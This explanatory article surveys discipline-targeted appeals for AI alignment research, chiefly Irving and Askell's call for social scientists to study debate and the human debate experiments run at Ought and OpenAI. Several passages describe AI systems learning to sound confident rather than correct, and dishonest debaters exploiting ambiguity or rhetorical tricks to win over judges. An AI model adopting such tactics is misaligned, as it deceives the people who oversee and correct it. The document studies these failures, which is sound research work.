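# Recruiting other disciplines to AI alignment: the appeals to social scientists, philosophers, economists and engineers, and what came of them

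## What is a discipline-targeted appeal, and why do alignment researchers write them?

A discipline-targeted appeal is an essay, talk or list of problems in which AI alignment researchers ask members of one field, such as economics or neuroscience, to work on alignment too. Researchers have written them since the 2010s. An appeal typically restates an alignment problem in terms the field already uses, so that its members can start with the tools they have.

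Alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Nobody knows how to write down what people want as a set of rules, so developers rely mostly on human feedback. They show people a system's outputs, ask which are better, train a second model to predict the answers, and adjust the first system until its outputs score well with the second model. Developers of today's chatbots combine human feedback with feedback from other AI systems, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues describe in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026). They also check outputs against a list of principles, which they have usually written themselves.

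This goes wrong when the person giving the feedback can't tell which output is better. The best-known appeal, Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), uses medical malpractice as an example. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a nerve injury after an operation counts as malpractice, and a paid rater has to choose between two well-written replies, one yes and one no. The rater knows little about medicine or law and picks the more confident reply. After a few thousand choices like this, the system learns to sound confident. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a system that learns only from such choices may have no notion of truth apart from what people call best.

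Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In the malpractice case, one system might bring up a scan that the surgeon never ordered, and the other a risk that the patient accepted in writing. The rater, now a judge, only has to follow the argument. Whether people can do that reliably is an empirical question about people, which an experimental psychologist is better trained to answer than a machine-learning engineer. Appeals to other disciplines start from observations like this.

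### The parts of an appeal

Some appeals are position papers, which argue at length that a field matters; Irving and Askell's essay is one. Others are lists of problems. Richard Ngo's *Technical AGI safety research outside AI* (2019) consists of 30 questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that probably need expertise from outside AI, such as how strongly economic pressures favor building general systems rather than narrow ones. Some are talks, such as Askell's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) at EA Global, an effective altruism conference.

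Most discipline-targeted appeals have four parts: a claim that alignment lacks some skill, a translation of the problem, a list of tasks, and an offer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, appeals to neuroscientists and includes the first three in unusual detail.

For Mineault and colleagues, the missing skill is neuroscience, which they say may hold keys to AI safety that are "currently underexplored and underutilized". They translate AI safety into a problem for neuroscientists by pointing to humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, who on the whole cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without disaster and cooperate. Those capacities come partly from the architecture of the brain, so a neuroscientist who works out how the brain produces them may have found something that engineers can build into a machine. Most of their proposals fall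 under one of three headings borrowed from a 2018 framework by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory: robustness (coping safely with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what its users mean rather than what they literally say) and assurance (checking that it works as intended).

To make AI more robust, for instance, a laboratory that records from the visual system could build a "digital twin", a model that reproduces the system's responses, then find out what makes the twin hard to fool and copy that into AI. The eight proposals range from fine-tuning AI on brain recordings to simulating a brain in biophysical detail. The authors acknowledge that many are embryonic, and that a full solution by detailed simulation is probably many years away.

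Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans may seem an odd model for a safe machine, given war and prejudice. They reply that engineers should copy selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to model other minds, and leave the rest. This requires that the good properties can be separated from the bad ones. That seems likely for perception but less so for cooperation, because the social instincts that make people loyal to their own group may also make them hostile to outsiders.

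Mineault and colleagues address funders as well as practising neuroscientists, hoping that AI safety money will follow. Other appeals offered jobs or grants directly. On OpenAI's web page for their 2019 essay, Irving and Askell advertised full-time posts for social scientists and described regular meetings with outside scholars. In 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a fund that offers grants of up to £1 million, plus computing credits, to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science. Ngo only invited readers to get in touch if they wanted to talk.

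### Law

Several appeals target lawyers. An early one, Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022), came out in a Northwestern University law journal. The fullest, the survey by Kolt and colleagues, has 17 authors, including legal scholars, philosophers and computer scientists.

They say alignment research has generally overlooked law, and they translate alignment well into problems lawyers know. Lawyers have long dealt with principal-agent problems, where someone acts on another's behalf and may not serve that person's interests, and with applying general rules to cases the drafters never pictured. A company that writes a page of principles and hopes its chatbot will apply them sensibly has both problems.

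Kolt and colleagues propose to use law in three ways. The simplest is to have AI systems follow the content of the law, so a system that markets a product would make no fraudulent claims, whether or not fraud law applies to machines. The second is to borrow law's methods of interpretation. Courts use rules of thumb called canons to settle ambiguous wording, and in 2025 He and colleagues explored whether these could settle ambiguities in Constitutional AI, the method by which the AI company Anthropic trains models on written principles. The third is to use legal concepts as a blueprint for building trust and cooperation between AI systems and the people who deal with them.

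Kolt and colleagues argue for this mainly on grounds of legitimacy. Democracies make law in public, through processes that citizens can hold to account, while companies write their principles largely in private. This is a real advantage, but it raises the question of whose law to use. The options include the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer is based, and where the people it affects live. Concepts such as criminal intent are also hard to apply to machines. Kolt and colleagues claim only that law sets a minimum standard for good behaviour, which seems right, since plenty of harmful conduct is legal.

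Their survey is written for computer scientists as much as for lawyers. It includes a glossary of legal terms and assigns the evaluations and technical work mainly to AI researchers, leaving the design of institutions to lawyers and governance researchers. Boeglin's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) is written mainly for lawyers. Boeglin, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, tried the article out on legal audiences and ended it with the implications of legal alignment for subjects they already work on, including tort liability and legal personhood. In an interview with The Regulatory Review, *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment* (2026), Boeglin presented legal concepts as an often overlooked complement to technical methods.

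### Why researchers write them

People who write appeals usually give one of two reasons. The first is that researchers have tried few approaches to alignment so far. Irving, by then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, made this point at a conference in October 2025. According to the write-up, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he said the field amounted to a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches. Tan Zhi Xuan similarly argued in a talk about philosophy that alignment researchers draw on the narrow set of views common in effective altruism and computer science, and that non-Western traditions might help with several of their problems.

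A thinly explored subject plausibly still holds some easy discoveries. But this argument supports new approaches in general and gives no reason to pick economists over, say, geologists. Seeking variety also doesn't guarantee it. *More academic diversity in alignment* reports that two programmes, Refine and PIBBSS, sought people from a broad range of backgrounds and partly failed to find them.

The other reason is that some of alignment's questions already belong to another field. For example, Nora Ammann's *List of fields/questions for interdisciplinary AI alignment research*, posted in July 2021, has ten main headings, from evolutionary biology to institutional economics, with a few leads under most of them. Evolutionary biologists study how an environment shapes the creatures in it, which bears on how a training environment shapes an AI system. Researchers who study organisations know about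 delegation, which includes handing a task to an AI system.

On the same page, Ammann shares a separate note about language. She writes that words work well enough to hold civilisations together, although nobody has a proof that ties words to meanings. She suggests that alignment, too, may only need to be reliable enough for practical purposes. She acknowledges that a system that optimises very hard may find gaps that ordinary speakers never do, but still thinks the idea is worth pursuing.

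Ammann cautions that some entries on the list are speculative, that in others she only gestures at a field, and that the selection reflects what she happened to have come across. In notes from the same day, now in *nora's Quick takes* (2021), she describes the work that would make such a list useful, which she calls epistemic translation. Someone has to understand a body of knowledge, see where it bears on the problem, and put it in a form that alignment researchers can use. For political philosophy, that might mean a mathematical definition of justice. She thinks almost nobody puts resources into producing such translations.

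Translation, in Ammann's sense, brings knowledge into alignment, whereas an appeal takes the alignment problem to the people who have that knowledge. One well-read person can translate, but an appeal works only if a number of specialists change what they work on. Ammann also recognizes that they might not, because it is safer for researchers to work on topics their colleagues already find interesting.

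Researchers disagree about which fields belong on such a list. *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* covers dozens, and its author complains that PIBBSS relies too much on analogies from fields that don't study AI, at the expense of fields that apply directly, such as control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. The complaint has some force, because a control theorist can offer a theorem rather than the suggestive parallel an evolutionary biologist might draw. But the theorem only applies if the AI system meets its assumptions, which is a lot to require. Either way, a list of dozens of fields gives researchers in any one of them little reason to take up alignment.

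### Appeals from 2015 to 2026

- January 2015: Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* has questions for economists, lawyers, ethicists and security researchers. It accompanied an open letter whose release Galef announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015).
- February 2019: Irving and Askell call for social scientists.
- October 2019: Ngo posts 30 questions for people outside AI. The Effective Altruism Forum copy also points to Wei Dai's problem list for philosophers.
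- By October 2019: Kaj Sotala makes the case for psychologists in *Cognitive Science/Psychology As a Neglected Approach to AI Safety*, which Ngo recommends in the same post.
- July 2021: Ammann posts her list of fields.
- 2022: Nay makes the case for law.
- November 2024: Mineault and colleagues address neuroscientists.
- 2025: UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* sets out problems field by field, with grants. For economists, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* recasts alignment as a search for incentives that lead strategic AI agents to good outcomes.
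- August 2025: Irving, in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, invites users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, including people new to safety.
- October 2025: Irving gives the keynote at that conference.
- January 2026: Kolt and colleagues survey legal alignment.
- August 2026: Boeglin addresses legal scholars.

The 2015 document is more a forerunner than a full appeal. It covers many fields at once, and Russell and colleagues mostly wanted economists and lawyers to work on the effects of AI, such as which jobs would disappear first and who pays when a self-driving car crashes. Boeglin and Kolt, by contrast, want lawyers to help decide how AI systems behave.

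### Sustained work

People in a discipline can notice an appeal without acting on it, so success here means sustained work, defined as at least three years of papers, paid posts or recurring meetings that involve members of that discipline.

Citation counts alone can't meet that test, because they don't show who is citing or why. Kolt and colleagues, for example, cite research agendas built on game theory, mechanism design and social choice in one sentence of their introduction, then say it remains to be seen how far anyone will develop them. Each agenda gains a citation from that sentence without a game theorist doing any work. Signatures, such as the more than 8,000 that the 2015 open letter had collected, are even weaker evidence because signing took only a minute.

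The test's drawback is that recent appeals can't pass it yet. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* won't be three years old until November 2027. The 60 projects in the Alignment Project's first round, which UK AISI chose from more than 800 applications, will reach the three-year mark later.

Law is a borderline case. Legal scholars published work in the nearly four years between Nay's article and Boeglin's, so law arguably passes if judged by papers. But most of the recent scholarship that Kolt and colleagues set out to systematise in their survey dates from 2025 and 2026, and so far the lawyers answering the appeal are largely the ones who wrote it. Kolt, Caputo, O'Keefe and Boeglin each wrote or co-wrote one of the recent articles. All four then worked on the survey, Kolt and Caputo as lead authors and the other two as core contributors, and Boeglin's article thanks the other three.

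## What did "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" argue in 2019?

Irving and Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in February 2019 in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, so it is old enough for the three-year test of sustained work. Both worked at OpenAI at the time. Irving had helped invent the alignment method called debate the year before, and Askell was a philosopher with a background in formal ethics. They wanted social scientists to run experiments on how well people judge arguments, and to start before any AI system could make the arguments.

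### Why the method depends on people

Irving and Askell start from the difficulty of writing down what people want. Askell illustrated this in her EA Global talk with the rule against harming someone needlessly, which most people understand. Knocking a person over while shaking their hand breaks the rule, but knocking them out of the way of a car doesn't. A programmer who tried to write out the difference would have to cover every other situation too, and would need a machine that can recognise harm. Recognition is itself hard. Buolamwini and Gebru had found that commercial programs for classifying people's gender misclassified about 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women.

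People can often tell which of two outcomes is better even when they can't explain why, so developers rely on human feedback. If people always answered accurately, any remaining problems would be for machine-learning researchers to solve.

But people have biases, and they tend to answer quickly when slower thought would serve them better. They may lack the knowledge, like the rater in the malpractice case. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more calculation than anyone can do in their head. Sometimes the right answer depends on local custom, such as how much a person should give back to someone who has trusted them with money. The wording of a question can also affect the answer, and OpenAI's page for *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions that people can judge how wrong an action is differently depending on whether the question includes the word "morally".

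A training method can therefore be mathematically sound and still produce a badly behaved system because of how people respond to its questions. Testing for this requires experiments on people, and Irving and Askell didn't think a background in machine learning was enough to run them.

That last step is the weakest, because a machine-learning researcher can read a textbook on experimental design or pay somebody to run the study. The argument so far therefore doesn't show that alignment needs its own social scientists. Irving and Askell's attempts to run debates themselves are better evidence that it does.

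### Reflective equilibrium

If people's answers are unreliable, developers need some other idea of what the right answer is. Irving and Askell borrow one from philosophy, called reflective equilibrium. Imagine that someone had all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as they liked, and had a helper who pointed out their biases in a way they could use. The right answer is whatever they would say then. (Philosophers, following John Rawls, usually mean something narrower: the point at which a person's principles and their verdicts on particular cases stop conflicting.)

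This gives alignment a target that nobody can observe and that may not exist. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden, who objects to picturing a human being as a perfectly rational creature inside an error-prone psychological shell. If Sugden is right, removing a person's errors might not leave a definite view. The same person might settle on different views depending on the order in which they heard the facts.

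Irving and Askell also expect people to keep disagreeing no matter how long they reflect. They think an aligned system should recognise such disagreements, and either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or hand the decision back to people. They say the system can usually do nothing when in doubt, but admit that this would not help in a car whose brakes have just failed.

Nobody can measure reflective equilibrium directly, so the practical question is whether some procedure moves people towards it. The candidates in 2019 included iterated amplification, in which people split a hard question into easier ones for a model to answer, and a variant called recursive reward modelling. Irving and Askell chose debate so that they could treat one method in depth. Debate was a sensible choice for their purpose because it uses people's ability to follow reasons as well as their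 preferences, and so has more ways to go wrong with real people than simply asking them a question does. They expected lessons about debate to apply partly to the alternatives.

### Alaska or Bali

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" explains debate with an example that first appeared in *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI system, Red, recommends Alaska, and the other, Blue, recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Red points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better, until Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has no answer, and Bali wins.

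The judge in this debate never hears about jet lag, the price of the flight or the weather in Alaska in January. A complete treatment of the question would be an enormous tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies, and a debate follows a single path through it. One path is enough if the debaters are good, because Red presumably led with its strongest objection, and if that one fails, the others would probably have failed too. For the same reason, Red can't switch to Hawaii halfway through. Irving and colleagues count a change of answer as a defeat because it concedes that Bali beat Alaska.

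The case for debate depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the honest debater only has to find one inconsistency. If the claim is true, a system trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth. But the claim can only be true if the judge notices the inconsistency.

### People in place of the machines

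In 2019 nobody could test this properly with AI systems, because no language model could sustain an argument, even about an everyday subject such as holidays. The only machine debate in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper used images instead of words. Two programs were given a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge identified the right digit 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen by the debaters, against 59.4% from six random pixels. The result was encouraging, but because the judge was a program, it didn't show how well people would judge a debate.

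Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters instead of waiting for AI systems that could. Two people can debate any topic before a human judge. The experiments involve no machine learning, so a psychologist could run them without writing code. They resemble the Wizard of Oz technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person plays the part of the computer, except that nobody in the debate experiments would be hidden.

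Each experiment would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given kind of question and a given judge. If researchers picked debaters at random and the honest ones won, they might only have learned that amateurs lie badly. An AI system that had practised over millions of debates would lie much better if lying helped it win. So researchers would have to train the debaters, let them practise against each other and keep the best, and only then test the judges. Even then, a better liar might exist. A change of topic could mean finding new debaters and starting again.

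### Choosing something to debate

Irving and Askell give nine criteria for a good debate task. Four concern the question. The experimenters must know the true answer, or they can't score the judge. Some false answer must be plausible. The full case for the truth must be too long to fit into the debate, or the honest debater could write out a proof. And the judge must be able to check something. For example, two people who have watched a coin land can't usefully debate the result in front of somebody who hasn't.

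Two other requirements make human debaters more like machines. The debaters must know more than the judge, as an advanced AI system would. They also mustn't give themselves away with a shaky voice or a long pause, since an AI system wouldn't. Showing judges a finished transcript removes some of these clues.

The seventh, a practical one, is that there must be enough questions, debaters and judges for the results to be statistically significant. The last two are preferences more than requirements. Ideally, a task would involve a known bias and resemble real uses of AI in fields such as science or ethics.

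It is hard to satisfy all nine criteria at once. Questions with plausible wrong answers tend to be harder than questions with known answers. Experts know more than the judge, but they are scarce and expensive, and outside law, politics and philosophy few have practice at building a misleading story. Ethical bias is one of the most important things to test, but people agree least about the right answers in ethics. Irving and Askell propose running many different experiments that each meet some of the criteria. They acknowledge that this takes longer and might miss problems that only show up in combination.

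One of their suggestions avoids the need for a known answer. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, putting white-sounding names on some and African American-sounding names on others, and the name affected the chance of a reply. Debaters could argue over whether to call such an applicant back. Nobody knows whether the applicant deserves the job, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so researchers could check whether a few rounds of argument reduce the name's effect. The difficulty is that judges in a debate would know they were in an experiment, unlike the employers.

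### The trial debates

In the simplest trial, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog while the judge sees a blank screen. One debater tells the truth and the other lies. They can talk to the judge and draw rectangles on the screen, and each may reveal a single pixel of the photograph.

Irving and Askell illustrate this with a picture of a puppy in front of some bricks. The honest debater draws a rectangle around a long, floppy ear. The liar draws a smaller one around part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that part of the cat's head should then be visible at a particular spot, where there is only brick. The liar answers that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater says there should then be an edge where the bricks cross in front of the animal, but the whole rectangle is one colour. The liar resigns. Each lie had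 led to a claim about a smaller part of the picture, and a single pixel would soon have settled the debate.

Irving and colleagues explained in 2018 that a debate can establish more than the one pixel it reveals. A debater can claim that a particular pixel is green without revealing it. If the claim is false, the opponent can reveal the pixel and win, so an opponent who doesn't has in effect agreed.

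The honest debater won most of the informal games. Irving and Askell were wary of concluding much from this, because the judge could expose a liar by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. A person who was lying would stumble, but an AI system might not, so a win of that kind wouldn't carry over to debates between AI systems.

They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. One debate was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve reasonably fast, and BPP contains those it can solve reasonably fast if it may toss coins and occasionally make an error. The question is roughly whether randomness gives computers any real advantage. The debaters could point to a short part of a Wikipedia definition. To avoid giveaways, they wrote out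 the debate with very little input from the judge, then showed the transcript to several more laypeople.

Even the layperson who had been in the room picked the dishonest debater. That judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, never corrected the misunderstanding.

In the next debate, Irving and Askell had the judge ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can work out whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. The liar claimed that a known algorithm does this quickly. Each side could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and after many detours the honest debater used this to show that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one. The liar's numbers did not add up to one, and every judge identified the liar.

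The judge's questions may have helped, but the topic had also changed, and Irving and Askell warn readers not to treat the transcript as data. Still, the two debates are the essay's best argument for bringing in experimenters, because a precaution against one source of error had introduced a worse one, and experimental psychologists spend years learning to spot that kind of mistake.

### How good does a judge have to be?

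Irving and Askell suspect that debate magnifies a judge's tendencies, good or bad. An honest debater can win by pointing out a judge's bias if the judge is willing to reconsider, but if the judge likes having the bias confirmed, a debater can win by confirming it. They suggest that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. In her talk, Askell described this as a threshold of "rationality and goodness" and called the idea speculative.

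An example in the 2018 paper suggests that good enough judges could exist. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. She must also state how many of them fall in the lower half of the range, which fixes how many fall in the upper half. Because her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. With that check and some addition and subtraction, the judge has caught a lie about a count that would have taken far too long by hand.

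Irving and colleagues prove that a judge of this kind can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They infer that beyond some level of judging ability, the skill of the debaters is practically the only limit. But the judge in the proof never makes a mistake, so the proof doesn't show how many mistakes a judge can make before the method fails, or whether people make fewer than that.

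A theorem about juries shows how much it can matter which side of a line the judges are on. The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, considered voters who choose between two answers, each independently and each with the same probability p of being right. With 11 voters, the probability that the majority is right is

C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k), added up for k from 6 to 11,

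where k is the number of voters who are right and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. With 101 judges the figures move to about 98% and 2%. So the same procedure makes good judges better and bad judges worse, and the line between them is at exactly one half.

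Irving and Askell mention the theorem when they ask whether groups judge better than individuals. The theorem is only an analogy for what happens to an AI system in training, because learning from verdicts differs from counting votes.

The theorem also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which they rarely are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists things that make voters right or wrong together, including shared evidence, shared concepts and a noisy or overheated room. If all 11 judges always agreed, the majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as one judge.

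In a less extreme case, two thirds of debates are straightforward, and each judge gets those right 80% of the time, while the other third are misleading, and each judge gets those right 20% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of 11 is right about 66% of the time instead of 75%. Adding more judges can't raise that above 67%, because it makes the majority even more likely to be wrong about the misleading third.

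Debate is especially vulnerable to this problem because all the judges read the same transcript, and one of the debaters may have been trying to mislead them. If that debater has found a trick that works on most people, adding more judges won't help much.

The example also counts against a single threshold, since the same judges are above it for straightforward debates and below it for misleading ones. Irving and Askell call the threshold model only an intuition, and note that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges would fall short on many of them. That seems the most likely possibility, and it would make learning which questions people can judge more urgent than learning how well they judge on average.

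In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models argue over who committed the crime in detective stories, and gave one side a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon or extra length. Among 369 human judges, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so everyday rhetoric may have less effect. The result doesn't prove that people are below the threshold, because an honest debater can use these tricks too. But training a debater on these verdicts would reward the tricks as well as good evidence.

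### Superjudges and the seven questions

Irving and Askell suggested that if ordinary judges aren't good enough, researchers might find, train or assemble "superjudges". They took the idea from research on forecasting. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and did so for years. These "superforecasters" succeeded partly by using methods that other people could learn. They improved with practice and did better still in teams. Among forecasters in general, even brief training helped for a year or more.

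The comparison is limited because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, while debate is meant for questions with no answer key. Irving and Askell recognise this and propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know. They give less attention to the fact that a debater in training would adapt to a judge's weaknesses, while world events don't adapt to a forecaster's.

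Their seven questions for social scientists follow fairly directly from the forecasting research:

1. How well do people judge debates by default, if researchers pick them at random and give them no training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones? They might compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, or of people who had more time to think.
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
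4. Can people learn to judge better, for instance through practice, tournaments or argument mapping (drawing diagrams of how claims support one another)?
5. Which questions do people answer well? Stating a probability as a frequency, such as 10 people in 100, may reduce some known errors.
6. Which rules would make debates easier to judge? Calm, factual statements might help, though Irving and Askell don't rule out that emotional ones would work better.
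7. Do groups judge better than individuals, and should they vote, talk it over or follow some more structured procedure?

Several of these go back to the 2018 paper, where Irving and colleagues sought remedies for belief bias, people's habit of judging an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. The third question matters most to the plan. Researchers can only test judges on questions with known answers, but developers would rely on them for questions whose answers aren't known. If the judges' skill doesn't transfer, good test results mean very little.

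Irving and Askell thought their task was in one way easier than ordinary social science. Psychologists who study everyday reasoning have to study people as they are, but alignment researchers can train the judges and drop those who do badly. If researchers decide that people can't judge some type of question, they can also stop AI systems from answering it.

### Which premises depended on weak models

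The central proposal, to have people play the debaters, made sense because language models were weak. When an audience member asked how much of the work was real, Askell said that people were standing in for language models that didn't exist yet. Some of the difficulties were specific to human debaters, such as experts who can't lie fluently or who cost too much. Liu and colleagues avoided those because language models wrote their debates. Now that models can do this, social scientists have less reason to keep machine learning out of their debate experiments.

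Another premise is now partly out of date. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very capable system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and up to tens of millions of short interactions. Feedback from AI systems now replaces some of that human work. Irving and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2018, proposing to train a model to predict the judges' verdicts and let it decide most debates. Such a model saves labour, but the better it predicts human judges, the more closely it will reproduce their mistakes.

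The rest of the argument doesn't depend on models being weak. People still have biases and limited time, and the wording of a question still affects the answer. Better models also make the judge's job harder, since their wrong answers are more convincing. Irving and Askell wrote, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." This is a little too strong, since people who use chatbots every day may get better or worse at spotting a bad argument. But it supports their view that research on judges would outlast any particular training method.

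Irving and Askell did not claim that their proposal was new. They pointed to earlier work that combined alignment with social science, including the Factored Cognition project at Ought, a research organisation that was already testing iterated amplification with people. Their main worry was that a method would work in experiments but later fail with advanced AI. They thought a negative result might be easier to trust, because they expected alignment to get harder as systems improved. They also hoped that comparisons would be more reliable than absolute scores, so that if one debate format beat another among people, it would probably do so among machines.

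Irving and Askell also admitted that, with so little experience outside machine learning, they couldn't specify all the experiments they needed. The essay contained seven broad questions and some promising sketches, but no study ready to run. Their request to social scientists included designing the studies, which they expected to take many conversations between the two fields. So they closed the essay by asking social scientists to talk to AI safety researchers, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

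## Were the experiments it asked for carried out, and what did they find?

Researchers ran many of the experiments, though rarely in the form Irving and Askell had sketched. From 2019 to 2023, teams at Ought, OpenAI and New York University had people argue for true and false answers before human judges. Later teams had language models argue instead, still with human judges. In some studies debate made no difference, and in others it clearly beat advice from a single expert. The OpenAI team also found a strategy that let dishonest debaters win, and didn't know how to stop it.

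### One step per judge

Ought's experiments were already under way when the essay came out, so its appeal did not prompt them. Ought wanted to know whether people who each see a small piece of a problem can solve it together, an idea known as factored cognition. At first, participants broke a task into smaller tasks and passed those on to others. In March 2019, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), they began instead to split up the work of checking an answer, which is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

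The new set-up was close to debate. A judge had to decide what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read only 650 characters of the review. Two experts had read all of it, and one gave an honest answer while the other gave a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new game, in which a different judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest. Nobody could lie about a quotation or its place in the text.

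Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of the strategies they found worked only for Pitchfork reviews. Even skilled players sometimes misread a question, and one such mistake could let the malicious expert win. The games also grew very long. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question. By October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

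A more controlled test followed in January 2020. For each of 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert, Ought (2020) had an expert write a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each participant judged one step of the argument without seeing the review, estimating how likely that step was to hold. If the participants who judged any step collectively found it weak, the main claim counted as false.

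The analysis covers 49 of the claims and 2,722 judgements. Without evidence, participants did no better than chance. With two levels of evidence, the method classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, or 69%. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

A rule that rejects an argument for one weak step protects against false claims, but it will also tend to reject true ones. Suppose an argument has four steps, about the average here, and judges accept a sound step 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will accept a fully sound argument with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With ten steps the figure is about 35%. The rule rejects more true claims as arguments get longer, which is a drawback for a method meant for very long arguments.

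The 69% figure is also inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%, and calling every claim false would have scored 51%. Ought disclosed this and called the experiment exploratory.

The mistakes are more informative than the score. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for that was scattered across the review, and the second expert could reply only with short quotations. Ought looked closely at nine false claims that judges had accepted under one of the settings. In eight, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

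Ought's work bears most on the last two of Irving and Askell's seven questions, about which rules make arguments easier to judge and whether groups judge better than individuals. Pooling judgements helped less than Ought had expected, because people disagreed so widely about the same step that the verdict depended on how the researchers combined their judgements. Letting the second expert explain a flaw in words might have fixed some of the errors, but Ought had not yet tried it. The titles of Ought's later posts show that it turned to forecasting and to building Elicit, an AI research assistant.

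### Physics debates at OpenAI

The most direct response came from OpenAI, Irving's employer, where a team called Reflection-Humans ran debates between people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work as following from the call for research on the human side of AI safety. Irving was one of the four main researchers.

The experiments began much as the essay recommended. Debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were to read the transcripts and pick a winner. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had seen either no arguments or an explanation of only one answer. But the team worried that the workers would rush, so it switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even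 when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

This is a discouraging answer to the essay's first question, how well people judge by default, because these judges were better than the default. It is also imprecise, because the team then dropped the statistical comparisons. Instead, they aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes. Whenever a debate failed, they worked out why and changed the rules. Barnes told the AI safety podcast host Filan (2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this and that they had been "fiddling around".

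The team had a reason for doing what a psychologist might call a pilot study with no main study after it. If an AI system is going to practise against the rules millions of times, honesty needs a systematic advantage, and a small but statistically significant one would not be reassuring.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need careful concepts and little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

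At first, dishonest debaters won by pretending not to understand questions or answering them with other questions, so that the judge lost track of which objections they had dealt with. Barnes and colleagues responded with a stricter format. Each debater makes a few short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round is about a single objection. The judge decides the debate on the last and narrowest point.

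Pinning debaters to a single claim exposed a different problem, ambiguous language. Suppose an iceberg with an air bubble floats in a full tub, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater says that the iceberg now sinks lower and its displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "its displacement" means that of the ice alone, it does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means that of the ice and the trapped air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater can choose the first meaning when the honest debater challenges the increase, and the second when the honest debater challenges the overflow.

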